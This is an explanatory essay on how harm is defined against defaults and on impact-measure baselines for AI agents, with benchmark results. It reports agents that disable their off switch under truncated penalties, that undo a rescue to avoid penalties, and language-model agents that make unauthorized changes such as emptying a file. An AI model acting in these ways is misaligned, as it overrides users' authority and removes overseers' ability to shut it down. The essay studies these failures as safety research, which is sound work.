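Another problem arises when a thief steals a man's clubs a moment before a second thief would have taken them. The man would have lost them anyway, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. Philosophers call this preemption. Richens and colleagues keep the second thief's actual behaviour fixed and ask what would have happened if the first thief had not stolen the clubs. The second thief in fact took nothing, so the man would still have them. They call this comparison path-specific because it leaves out effects that pass through the second thief.

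Richens and colleagues do not always want to leave out such effects. Suppose a thief takes $1 from a man and thereby stops a more skilful thief from taking $2. Most people would say the first thief harmed the man. Suppose instead that a captor is about to torture a man to death, and a bystander who cannot rescue the man shoots him to spare him the torture. Philosophers who discuss this case say the bystander did not harm him. The causal models of the two cases are identical apart from the labels. Richens and colleagues use path-specific harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because the bystander shot the man to prevent the torture. This gives the intuitive verdicts, but the bystander's reason is not in the causal model, so a program could not choose between the two measures from the model alone.

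### A default value instead of a default action

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. By their definition, an event harms someone if her outcome falls below that default and she got that outcome rather than a better one because the event happened rather than some alternative.

Their test for causation changes the event but can hold other facts as they actually were, so it handles the case of the two thieves without a separate choice of path.

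The default value separates harms from failures to benefit. A friend who had no reason to expect golf clubs does not fall below the default by not getting them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect tips and rely on them for income, but only fails to benefit a waiter in European countries where nobody expects one. The causal structure and the utilities can be the same in both places, so the default value alone can determine whether the customer harms the waiter.

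A default value can also be a norm. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the default for a patient, as for everyone, is to be alive and healthy. But an outcome that falls short of this default does not always harm her. If the best surgery available gives only temporary relief, a successful operation leaves the patient below the default without harming her, because no alternative would have done better.

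Suppose that, in the hearing example, a clinic could give each of the four people the device but withholds it. Whether this counts as harm depends on the default, as the table shows.

| Person | Score without the device | Default action: do nothing | Default action: fit the device | Default value: the norm of 70 | Default value: earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | no harm | harm | harm | no harm |
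| Ben | 70 | no harm | harm | no harm | no harm |
| Cara | 40 | no harm | harm | harm | harm |
| Dan | 70 | no harm | harm | no harm | harm |

If the default action is the same for everyone, all four people get the same verdict. Fitting the device gains each person 30 points compared with inaction, so the harm penalty is zero. Harm-penalized utility therefore restores the line between harm and benefit but does not separate Ana from Ben. A default value of 70 does separate them, because 70 is the norm. A default policy of fitting the device to anyone who would otherwise score below 70 also separates them, but only because it contains the same norm.

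### The dispute about defaults

Beckers and colleagues object that measuring harm against a default action can miss an obvious harm. A doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her original condition. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks whether the drug harmed her would naturally compare it with no treatment. This is a reasonable answer, but the definition then gives the right result only if the person using it already knows which comparison matters.

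Richens and colleagues raise a similar problem for default values. A thief steals money from a man, and a colleague takes pity on the man and gives him the same amount. If the default is what he originally had, his outcome is not below it, so the theft does not count as harming him. It would count only if the default were higher than anything he ever had. This seems a stronger objection than the one about the allergic reaction, because no natural choice of default avoids it.

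Their other example concerns a soldier who is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sniper kills the soldier. On the definition in terms of default values, the officer harmed him, because the test for causation allows us to imagine a rescue while holding fixed that the first sniper did not shoot. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

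Two people who agree on the default may still disagree about the alternatives. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. It will hit the other car in 8 seconds, but its maker allows drivers 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, who would have suffered worse injuries in a collision. With "uninjured" as the default, the car harmed him. It strictly harmed him only if some alternative would also have left him no worse off than the fence did. The maker considers only two options, the fence and the collision, and finds no strict harm. The driver adds a third option, an immediate alert, and claims that he could then have steered around the other car. The definition does not settle whether he could have, which is the factual question behind their disagreement.

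### What data can reveal

Even with an agreed default, someone has to estimate the harm. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2026) ask when it can be estimated. They use potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each available option. When the choice is whether to give a single treatment, patients fall into four groups: those who survive either way, those who die either way, those who survive only if treated, and those who survive only if untreated. A trial finds how many patients survive with treatment and how many survive without it. It can't determine how many are in each group, because no patient receives both options.

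Koch and Imai study loss functions, which are utilities with the sign reversed. A loss is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and on only one potential outcome, plus, optionally, a term that does not depend on the decision. They prove that data can identify the difference in expected loss between any two policies if and only if the loss is additive. A difference is identified if it is the same in every population consistent with the data. They assume that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes given the patients' measured characteristics, and that every option has some chance of being used, as in a good randomized trial.

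Under the principle "first, do no harm", killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. This leads to a loss that is not additive, because the extra penalty applies only to a patient who would survive without treatment but die with it, and so depends on both potential outcomes.

An additive loss can include regret, but with two options it ranks them the same way an ordinary loss would. Suppose the loss is 1 if the patient dies, plus 0.5 if she would have survived under the option the doctor did not choose. The regret term equals 0.5 for each option under which she would survive, minus 0.5 if she survives under the chosen one. The first part is the same whatever the doctor decides, so it cancels when the options are compared, as a fixed baseline does. This leaves an ordinary loss that gives survival a weight of 1.5 instead of 1. Koch and Imai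 state that every additive loss reduces to an ordinary one in this way when there are two options.

With two options, if trial data are enough to compare policies by expected loss, the objective ranks those policies as some outcome-ranking objective would. A designer who wants an objective that penalizes harm more heavily than it rewards benefit therefore needs more than trial data to compare policies.

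Additive losses can express more when there are three or more options. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release an arrestee, release her under supervision or detain her until trial. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision. Data can identify this regret because it depends on only one potential outcome, and it does not cancel because it applies to only one decision. The judge may also want an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. That penalty depends on two potential outcomes, so the data cannot identify it.

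As an exception, every counterfactual loss is additive if outcomes have only two values and a monotonicity condition holds. Roughly, monotonicity means that moving from one option to the next never makes anyone's outcome worse, so it assumes that the harm a doctor is worried about never happens.

Richens and colleagues accept that the causal model is often unknown and suggest penalizing the largest harm consistent with the data. The share of patients whom a treatment kills can't exceed the share who would survive without it, or the share who die with it. In their example, the resulting upper bound is 0.2 for both treatments. An agent that used this bound would be suitably cautious, but it couldn't tell treatment 1 from treatment 2 without evidence about how the treatments cause death, such as tests for the allergy.

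### Russian roulette

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil (2025) argue that harm-averse rules can give absurd advice. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) describe Gelman and Mikhaeil's example. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Anyone who wants to live should choose the second. But a counterfactual utility can favor the first if it gives 1 point when the first gun spares a player the second would have killed, and only half a point in the opposite case.

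If the results of the two guns are independent, the calculation is:

- The first gun alone spares the player with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, which is worth 5/42.
- The second gun alone spares the player with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, which is worth 3/42.

The second gun scores lower by 2/42, or 1/21, so the rule recommends the deadlier gun.

This rule ranks the guns the same way as harm-penalized utility with λ = 1 and the deadlier gun as the default. Switching to the safer gun brings a benefit of 6/42 and a harm of 5/42, but the harm counts double and so outweighs the benefit. If the safer gun is the default, harm-penalized utility recommends it. The absurdity therefore comes largely from an unsuitable baseline, since the player has no reason to treat the deadlier gun as the default.

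The independence assumption matters too. If everyone who would survive the first gun would also survive the second, switching harms nobody, and the rule recommends the safer gun by a margin of 1/84. Each gun's chance of death is the same with or without independence, so this is another case of the identification problem.

Koch and colleagues argue that the numbers look reasonable in another setting, where a judge either releases an arrestee or requires cash bail, and the outcome is whether the police arrest her again before trial. About 83% of people avoid another arrest after release, and about 86% do so with bail. If each person's outcomes under the two options are independent, bail prevents another arrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who gives more weight to harm the state causes than to harm it prevents could reasonably choose release.

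This is a good reason to think that the Russian roulette case does not discredit every asymmetric rule, but it is a less convincing argument that anyone needs one. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary utility can also reverse the ranking if it subtracts a fixed amount for one option. A judge who thinks bail is a burden could use that utility without estimating what would have happened to each person.

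Gelman and Mikhaeil's example proves that a harm-averse rule can choose an option with lower survival. Harm aversion is meant to allow this, since anyone who gives extra weight to harm has to accept lower expected utility in some cases. The loss looks pointless in their example because the player gets nothing in return.

### Three tuberculosis treatments

*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises a different objection. It uses a hypothetical example of patients with latent tuberculosis, with six outcomes ranked from worst to best: death within a year (1), extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), latent tuberculosis (4), a cure with side effects (5) and a cure without them (6). Each outcome's utility equals its rank.

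| Treatment | Results | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 of patients at 1, 5/6 at 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 at 2, 1/2 at 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 at 3, 1/6 at 6 | 3.5 |

Suppose a hospital switches to a new treatment whenever it would help at least as many patients as it would harm, compared with the current treatment. Strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with no treatment, so the hospital adopts them. Weak antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with strong ones, so the hospital switches again. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the hospital returns to no treatment, where it started. These ranges cover every way the potential outcomes could combine.

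Rankings that form a loop like this are intransitive. If a decision-maker would pay a little for every switch, others could take her money indefinitely by offering her each switch in turn. Ranking the treatments by expected utility avoids the loop, because all three tie.

The example shows that counting the people who gain and lose can lead to a cycle. As Sawant and Stensrud point out, this measure of harm ignores how much better or worse each result is. Harm-penalized utility takes those amounts into account and does not produce the cycle. All three treatments have the same expected utility, so by Theorem 1 the expected benefit of every switch equals its expected harm. With λ above zero, the hospital would therefore reject every switch.

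More generally, suppose an agent always uses the current treatment as its default and switches only if the new treatment has a higher harm-penalized utility. The gain in expected utility must then exceed λ times the expected harm. Every switch therefore raises expected utility, so no series of switches can return to its starting point.

The agent's choice may still depend on where it starts. In this example, a hospital that begins with weak antibiotics keeps using them, and one that begins with no treatment continues to give none. If the hospital uses the same default in every comparison, it can rank the treatments consistently, but it always ranks the default first when expected utilities are equal. Harm aversion of this kind favours the status quo. Conservatives in Cohen's sense will welcome this, though it will worry anyone who suspects status quo bias.

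### Coherence over all potential outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms describe consistent preferences over risky options. They include transitivity and independence. Under independence, someone who prefers A to B must still prefer A when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third option. Gelman and Mikhaeil claim that counterfactual utilities violate these axioms.

Koch and colleagues show that the answer depends on what counts as an outcome. In their framework, a full outcome includes the decision, the person's characteristics and her potential outcomes under every option. "She took treatment 2, died, and would have lived without it" is therefore a different outcome from "she took treatment 2, died, and would have died anyway". Maximizing expected counterfactual utility satisfies all the axioms when outcomes are described this way. This is like including Dan's history in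 his outcome, except that the description also covers what would have happened under the other options.

If we describe options only by their realized results, the preferences can violate the axioms. Koch and colleagues consider two ways of translating preferences over full outcomes into preferences over realized ones. In the first, which they say Sawant and Stensrud use, an option's value depends on the menu of alternatives, and the resulting preferences can be intransitive. The second, which Koch and colleagues call context-dependent, always gives a transitive order. The tuberculosis cycle and the coherence theorem are compatible because they concern different descriptions of the same choices.

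The framework also explains what data can and cannot identify. Someone with an ordinary utility function does not care about the results of options she did not choose. Someone with an additive utility function may care about each of those results separately, but not about how they combine in the same person. Harm aversion requires caring about that combination, because it depends on whether the patients who die with treatment would have lived without it.

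Koch and colleagues also use counterfactual utility to describe how people choose. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This is a version of the Allais paradox, and no ordinary utility of money alone fits both choices. If $0 is worth nothing, the first choice requires $3,000 to be worth more than 80% as much as $4,000, and the second requires it to be worth less. A utility that includes regret at missing a better result can fit both choices if the lotteries are independent and the regret is strong enough.

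Gelman and Mikhaeil propose a different way to avoid the Russian roulette result. They treat a person's outcome under each option as random and average over that randomness before comparing the options. Koch and colleagues reply that there is more than one way to do this. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the resulting rule makes the same recommendations as an ordinary utility, so it no longer treats harm and benefit asymmetrically. The rule also violates the independence axiom unless the utility is additive.

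The coherence theorem shows that harm-averse preferences can be consistent if outcomes are described more finely. But allowing finer descriptions means the theorem places little restriction on what someone may prefer. A player who chooses the deadlier gun because it is the default can satisfy every axiom. So can a clinic that uses a hearing score of 70 as its default and helps Ana before Ben, or one that uses inaction as its default and treats them alike.

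## Which line each impact-measure baseline draws

Harm-penalized utility compares one act with one default. An AI agent that works for hours needs such a comparison at every step, and its designer can't list everything it should leave alone. Impact measures are meant to make such a list unnecessary. The designer penalizes the agent for any change to the world and relies on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for changes the task requires.

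Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(s, a) − β × d(current state; baseline state).

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, d measures the distance between the resulting state and the baseline, and β sets the penalty per unit of distance. Suppose an agent could save a second by walking through a vase. A suitable β makes the penalty for breaking the vase larger than the reward for saving a second, but keeps the penalty for breaking eggs no larger than the reward for making an omelette.

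Besides the starting-state baseline and the inaction baseline, which assumes the agent has done nothing since it was switched on, researchers use a **stepwise inaction baseline**, the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. None of the three describes how things ought to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not as a value for judging performance. Penalizing departures from such a state can still make sense. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that people have generally arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty for large changes is a rough substitute for a full account of what they want left alone. This is a good assumption about a living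 room but a worse one about a hospital, where patients come because they want something to change.

### How far a state is from the baseline

An early deviation measure is based on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Reachability, R(x; y), is 1 if the agent is already at y, and otherwise shrinks by a factor γ for each step the agent needs to get there from x. If γ is 0.99 and the trip takes ten steps, reachability is about 0.90. If γ is 1, reachability depends only on whether the trip is possible. The unreachability measure is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline, so a single irreversible action raises it to its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one.

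Relative reachability corrects this by counting all the states the agent can no longer reach. For each possible state s, we take the reachability of s from the baseline, subtract its reachability from the current state, and replace a negative result with zero. The measure is the average of these values over all states. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, each either intact or broken, which makes four possible states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of them, and with γ at 1 the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, and the penalty is 0.75.

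Alexander Turner and his co-authors proposed attainable utility, which uses goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of reward functions unrelated to the task, and the measure is how much the agent's ability to earn reward under each one has changed.

Either measure can use truncated differences, which count only decreases, or absolute differences, which also count increases. Suppose an action raises the reward the agent could earn on one goal from 10 to 14 and lowers it on another from 10 to 8. The average absolute difference is 3 and the average truncated difference is 1. Relative reachability normally uses truncated differences and attainable utility normally uses absolute ones, but Krakovna and colleagues treat this choice as independent of the rest of the design and test both versions of each measure.

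### The four patients again

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to fit a person with a device. The deviation is the difference in hearing points between the person's score and the baseline, and β is 1. The agent starts running today, when Ana scores 40 and Ben, Cara and Dan score 70. Each cell shows the penalty for fitting the device, then the penalty for leaving the person without it once Cara's disease has run its course.

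| Person | Starting state, absolute | Starting state, truncated | Inaction, absolute | Inaction, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Ben | 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Cara | 0 / 30 | 0 / 30 | 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Dan | 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The starting-state baseline separates Cara from the other three. With absolute differences, the agent has a reason to protect her hearing and to refuse everyone else, which is an extreme form of Cohen's bias towards what already exists. With truncated differences, the agent still has a reason to treat Cara, but the penalty gives it no reason to treat or refuse the others.

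Anyone who thinks of Dan's treatment as restoration will think this line misclassifies it. If someone had switched the agent on before his accident, it would incur a penalty of 30 for leaving him as he is, so whether he counts as a patient depends on when the agent was switched on.

Under the inaction baseline, all four rows are identical. Absolute differences make the agent reluctant to help anybody. Truncated differences penalize it only for leaving someone worse off than inaction would, so it gets no penalty here for either treating or refusing. This puts the line between harm and benefit, where harm-penalized utility also puts it.

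Ana and Ben get the same result in every column, even though they start 30 points apart. Each measure depends only on the distance from that person's own baseline, and a score of 70 has no special status.

At the moment of fitting, the stepwise inaction baseline gives the same penalties as the inaction baseline, provided the agent looks far enough ahead. If Cara's disease takes a year, her hearing tomorrow will be about 70 with or without the device, so comparing tomorrow's states shows no difference. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent took its action and then did nothing more, and compare this with what would happen if it skipped the action and did nothing more.

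Hearing points are a simplification, because relative reachability measures the agent's options, not anyone's health. This matters most for permanent cures. Suppose the only two states are Ana's hearing at 40 and at 70, and an implant would raise it to 70 permanently. If the agent does nothing, both states remain reachable, since it could still fit the implant later. After the operation, only 70 is reachable. Even with truncated differences and γ at 1, the penalty is 0.5, the same as for a permanent loss. A removable device would incur no penalty. Counting only decreases in reachability therefore does not guarantee that improvements in people's lives go unpenalized.

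### A meal and a vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure in small grid environments. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. On their scale, 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 is the unwanted behaviour they were testing for.

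In the first test, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it usually left the dish alone. With a starting-state baseline, the agent removed the dish and scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility. With either inaction baseline, the agent did almost as well as possible.

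An eaten meal is a loss relative to the starting state, and removing the dish prevents it. In both this case and Cara's treatment, something irreversible will happen unless the agent intervenes, and the agent is penalized if it lets the change happen. People want Cara treated but don't want the dish removed, and nothing in the starting state reflects that difference.

The cruder unreachability measure did not cause interference here because no action could restore the starting state. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum of 1 whatever the agent did, so it did not affect the agent's choices. Fixed baselines cancel out of expected utility in the same way.

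In the second test, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designers wanted the agent to take the vase off and then stay put. The table shows the results for the two finer measures.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, γ below 1, truncated | vase saved | vase put back | vase saved |
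| Relative reachability, γ below 1, absolute | vase saved | vase put back | vase saved |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1, truncated | vase saved | vase saved | vase saved |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1, absolute | vase saved | vase put back | vase saved |
| Attainable utility, truncated | vase saved | sometimes saved | vase saved |
| Attainable utility, absolute | vase saved | vase put back | vase saved |

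Taking a vase off a belt before it breaks is clearly prevention. The inaction baseline counts it as a change, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back. Researchers call this offsetting. The third row is an exception because the agent can reverse the rescue. With γ at 1 and truncated differences, a reversible action incurs no penalty, so there is nothing to offset. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the result for attainable utility was mixed because learning had not converged.

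Suppose an agent earns 50 points once for fitting Cara's device, her disease would otherwise take her hearing to 40 within the first month, and β is 0.1. With absolute differences and an inaction baseline, the agent loses 3 points a month for her 30 extra points of hearing. Over a year, it ends up with 50 − 36 = 14 points if it leaves the device in place, and 50 − 3 = 47 if it removes the device after one month. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 3 points when it fits the device and nothing afterwards, so it ends up with 47 if it leaves the device in place. It would lose another 3 by removing the device, because her hearing with the device has become the baseline.

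The failures in these tests are quite strong evidence, since they occurred at the best value of β the experimenters could find. The successes are weaker evidence because a real designer has no hidden score to identify which β works, and would not need an impact measure if she had one.

Truncated differences leave the agent free to help people, but they can also let it disable its off switch. In a third test, the switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal. Under the inaction baseline, agents with the truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, and agents with the absolute versions left it alone. An agent that stays on can do more than one that is off, and a truncated measure does not penalize gains. Absolute differences penalize this gain in the agent's power, but they also penalize helpful changes, which Krakovna and colleagues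 acknowledge as a drawback.

### When people want the agent to undo its work

The stepwise baseline stopped the agent from putting the vase back, and for a time researchers considered it the best choice. Victoria Krakovna (posting on LessWrong as Vika, 2020) explained why it isn't good enough in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent on its way to the shops has to open the front door. Once the door is open, it will stay open if the agent does nothing more, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close it.

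In her other, more serious example, a self-driving car accelerates towards its destination while a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further along the road. With inaction rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. From then on the collision is the default, so running the red light adds no penalty, while stopping would probably count as an impact. An inaction baseline compares the collision with a world in which the car never set off, so it gives the agent a reason to stop.

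Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both return the world to how it would have been without the agent. Vika distinguishes them by the purpose of the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shops, whereas keeping the vase intact was the purpose of the rescue. No baseline contains that information, so she proposes to put it in the reward. If the agent earns a point in every state where the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt, then breaking it later loses more reward than it avoids in penalty, and the designer can go back to the inaction baseline. If the reward can't be changed this way, the designer could restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward.

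Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding every state in which the task stays done:

- Such a state can have bad side effects of its own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may lead the agent to ignore them.
- Many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns its reward a little at a time.
- An agent that keeps earning after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

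They suggest using a causal graph of the task. The agent would have to leave alone whatever the goal state causes, such as the intact vase, but could undo anything else. They admit that nobody has extended this approach to tasks without a clear goal.

Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that short-term offsetting is often welcome, but that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. Suppose Ben has worn his device for ten years and trained as a piano tuner. An agent with an inaction baseline and absolute differences would still score his hearing as 30 points too high. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a block of actions and compares the whole block with inaction from that point. The agent can then offset its effects within the block, but has no reason to undo what it did in earlier blocks.

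### Omissions

The two inaction baselines assign no penalty to doing nothing, though it is sometimes the worst thing an agent can do. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. A bad default also makes the baseline too lenient. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the default on a winding road is always a crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled anyway. Similarly, if Cara's disease would have left her completely deaf, an agent could botch her treatment and leave her with a score of 5 without being penalized under a truncated measure.

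In the comments on Krakovna's post, adamShimi asked whether an impact measure should judge if the baseline is good or bad, since the default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes a bad outcome, such as a pedestrian's death. Krakovna replied that the baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. If the agent is never deployed and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact. She suspected that the contrary intuition comes partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would remain without that word.

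She is right about what the measure is for, since an agent held responsible for every death it failed to prevent would have a reason to interfere everywhere. But she also settles a moral question by definition when she excludes letting someone die from the agent's impact. For a rescue robot or an automated ward, most of what can go wrong is a failure to act.

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a side-effect penalty that used a stepwise inaction baseline and truncated differences. They built gridworlds from the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns a point for reaching a goal and can smash vats along the way. In the simplest version with a trapped person, the vat stood on the shortest route to the goal. Without the penalty,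 the agent smashed the vat only to save time, which freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the penalty, it freed the person in 0.3% of episodes. The trapped person was part of the baseline, so the agent was penalized for breaking the vat but not for leaving her there.

Tong and colleagues then added a term for the other person's welfare, which compares her prospects after the agent's action with her prospects if it did nothing. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%. When the agent had to make a detour to reach the trapped person, the rate was zero with no added terms or with the penalty alone, and 99.8% with both terms. The new term also uses an inaction baseline, but it rewards improvement as well as penalizing harm, which is enough to make the agent help but not to make it help Ana before Ben.

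### A policy for what normally happens

One way to repair the inaction baseline is to replace doing nothing with a sensible default policy. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the default, though they expect such a policy to be hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a safe policy, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner (TurnTrout) proposed training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction and help encode what should normally happen.

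This proposal changes which line the agent draws. If the default policy is again to fit the device to anyone who would otherwise score below 70, the agent now distinguishes Ana from Ben, because the policy contains the norm. With absolute differences, the agent incurs a penalty of 30 for leaving Ana or Cara without the device, and the same penalty for giving it to Ben or Dan. With truncated differences, the penalty for leaving Ana or Cara without it is still 30, but there is no penalty for giving it to Ben or Dan. If the designer instead trains the policy on a clinic's past decisions, the norm will be whatever that clinic used to do, including its mistakes.

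### Which changes are bad

Deviation measures also need a way to weigh how much each change matters. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty weight β doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one still allows the toxic reaction. The same penalty would discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost. Lindner and colleagues conclude that an impact measure needs some notion of value to tell harmful changes from neutral and good ones, and that how to specify one remains an open problem.

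Naiff and Goel similarly conclude that someone has to select the features that people care about. They give an extreme case in which an agent measures impact by the amount of matter it displaces. A slight disturbance to the Earth's motion that shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years then counts as a larger impact than the death of every human being. Designers can select features to some extent with attainable utility, by choosing the goals, and with relative reachability, by giving some states more weight than others.

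The weights are unlikely to be simple. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will give up some of their resources to avoid killing animals. When sparing the animal meant giving up resources, every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. A penalty that weighted every death equally would not produce that pattern. Whether the pattern is defensible depends on values, which cannot be derived from a measure of change.

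Rohin Shah and his co-authors proposed in 2019 to learn such values from the state of the world. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that people have already optimized their surroundings, and infers from the result which features they care about. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been walking around it. The agent can then use the starting state as evidence of a norm without treating every feature of it as worth keeping.

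This method comes closer than any other proposal here to inferring a norm without asking anyone. Krakovna and colleagues expect it to cause interference in changing environments, since it still uses the starting state as a baseline. It also has little evidence to use in medicine, because it can recover preferences only about things that people have been able to control. An observer can infer a preference from the vase's position because people put it there, but can't infer what Ana would prefer from her hearing score of 40, because nobody arranged for her to have it.

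### Many small changes

The stepwise baseline resets at every step, so it keeps no record of how far the agent has already moved the world. Suppose an agent manages the battery in Ben's device and earns 1.5 points of reward each time it saves power by lowering his hearing by one point. With β at 1 and a stepwise baseline, each cut incurs a penalty of 1, for a net gain of 0.5. After 30 cuts, Ben's hearing has fallen from 100 to 70, and the agent has earned 45 points of reward and lost 30 to penalties. With an inaction baseline, the agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each lost point of hearing at every remaining step, so a cut is worth making only at the last step.

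Thirty one-point cuts carry the same total penalty as a single cut of 30 points. But the penalty for each small cut stays the same however much Ben has already lost, so if one cut is worth making, all 30 are. If the designer also tells the agent to ignore deviations of less than two points, none of the 30 cuts is penalized. Once Ben is at 70, that is his baseline. Giving him back what he lost would then count as an improvement, and with absolute differences the agent would be penalized for it.

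It is unclear whether people would notice such a drift in time. A passage in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, a discussion on Turner's website, compares the belief that we would not let things go wrong gradually to the wishful thinking that would also rule out wars and slow environmental disasters.

### From grids to language-model agents

The gridworld scores are weak evidence about other settings. Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability between every pair of states and gave the agent a perfect simulator of inaction, and they say that exact relative reachability is intractable in more complex environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that these measures require the agent to observe the state of its environment, which an agent in the open world can't fully do. Real environments are also sensitive to small disturbances. Lindner and colleagues point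 out that if almost any action leads to a very different future, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may fail to prevent real harm.

The reasoning about incentives generalizes better, because it depends on the form of the reward and not on the grid. Any agent that is rewarded once for a rescue and penalized continuously for departing from inaction has an incentive to undo the rescue, if it plans well enough to notice that incentive. But few developers of language-model agents use a reward of this form, so the finding is a warning about a design rather than a description of current systems.

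*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes closest to applying an impact measure directly to language-model agents. Its method scores each action an agent proposes and subtracts a penalty for how far several overseers' ratings of that action differ from their ratings of a cautious baseline action. The penalty uses absolute differences, so an action the overseers rate above the baseline gets the same penalty as one they rate equally far below it.

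Most recent work measures side effects after the fact and has largely moved away from inaction as the baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized, and any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, counted as collateral damage. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. On tasks with an ambiguous request, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything, the rate was 38.8%.

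A list of permissions sets a norm for what the agent may do, not for what condition anyone should be in. If a user asks for a reply to a customer and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, the comment is a violation even if it helps. The benchmark measures whether the agent stayed within its authority rather than whether anyone was worse off, so it treats unrequested improvements and unrequested damage alike, as a measure based on absolute difference does.

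*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for damage instead. Its coding tasks have slightly altered instructions, and each has a separate test for one harm. In one task, the user wants the contents of a second file added to a first, and wants to be able to run the script again without adding them twice. One agent did this by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, the agents evaluated completed 95% of the 150 tasks, but only 37% without the harm. The benchmark includes only tasks on which some agent had already both succeeded and done the harm, so the 37% figure doesn't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. The tests resemble a truncated comparison with a state the user would want to keep, but each covers a single harm that a language model had identified in advance, so they still require the list of harms that impact measures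 were supposed to make unnecessary.

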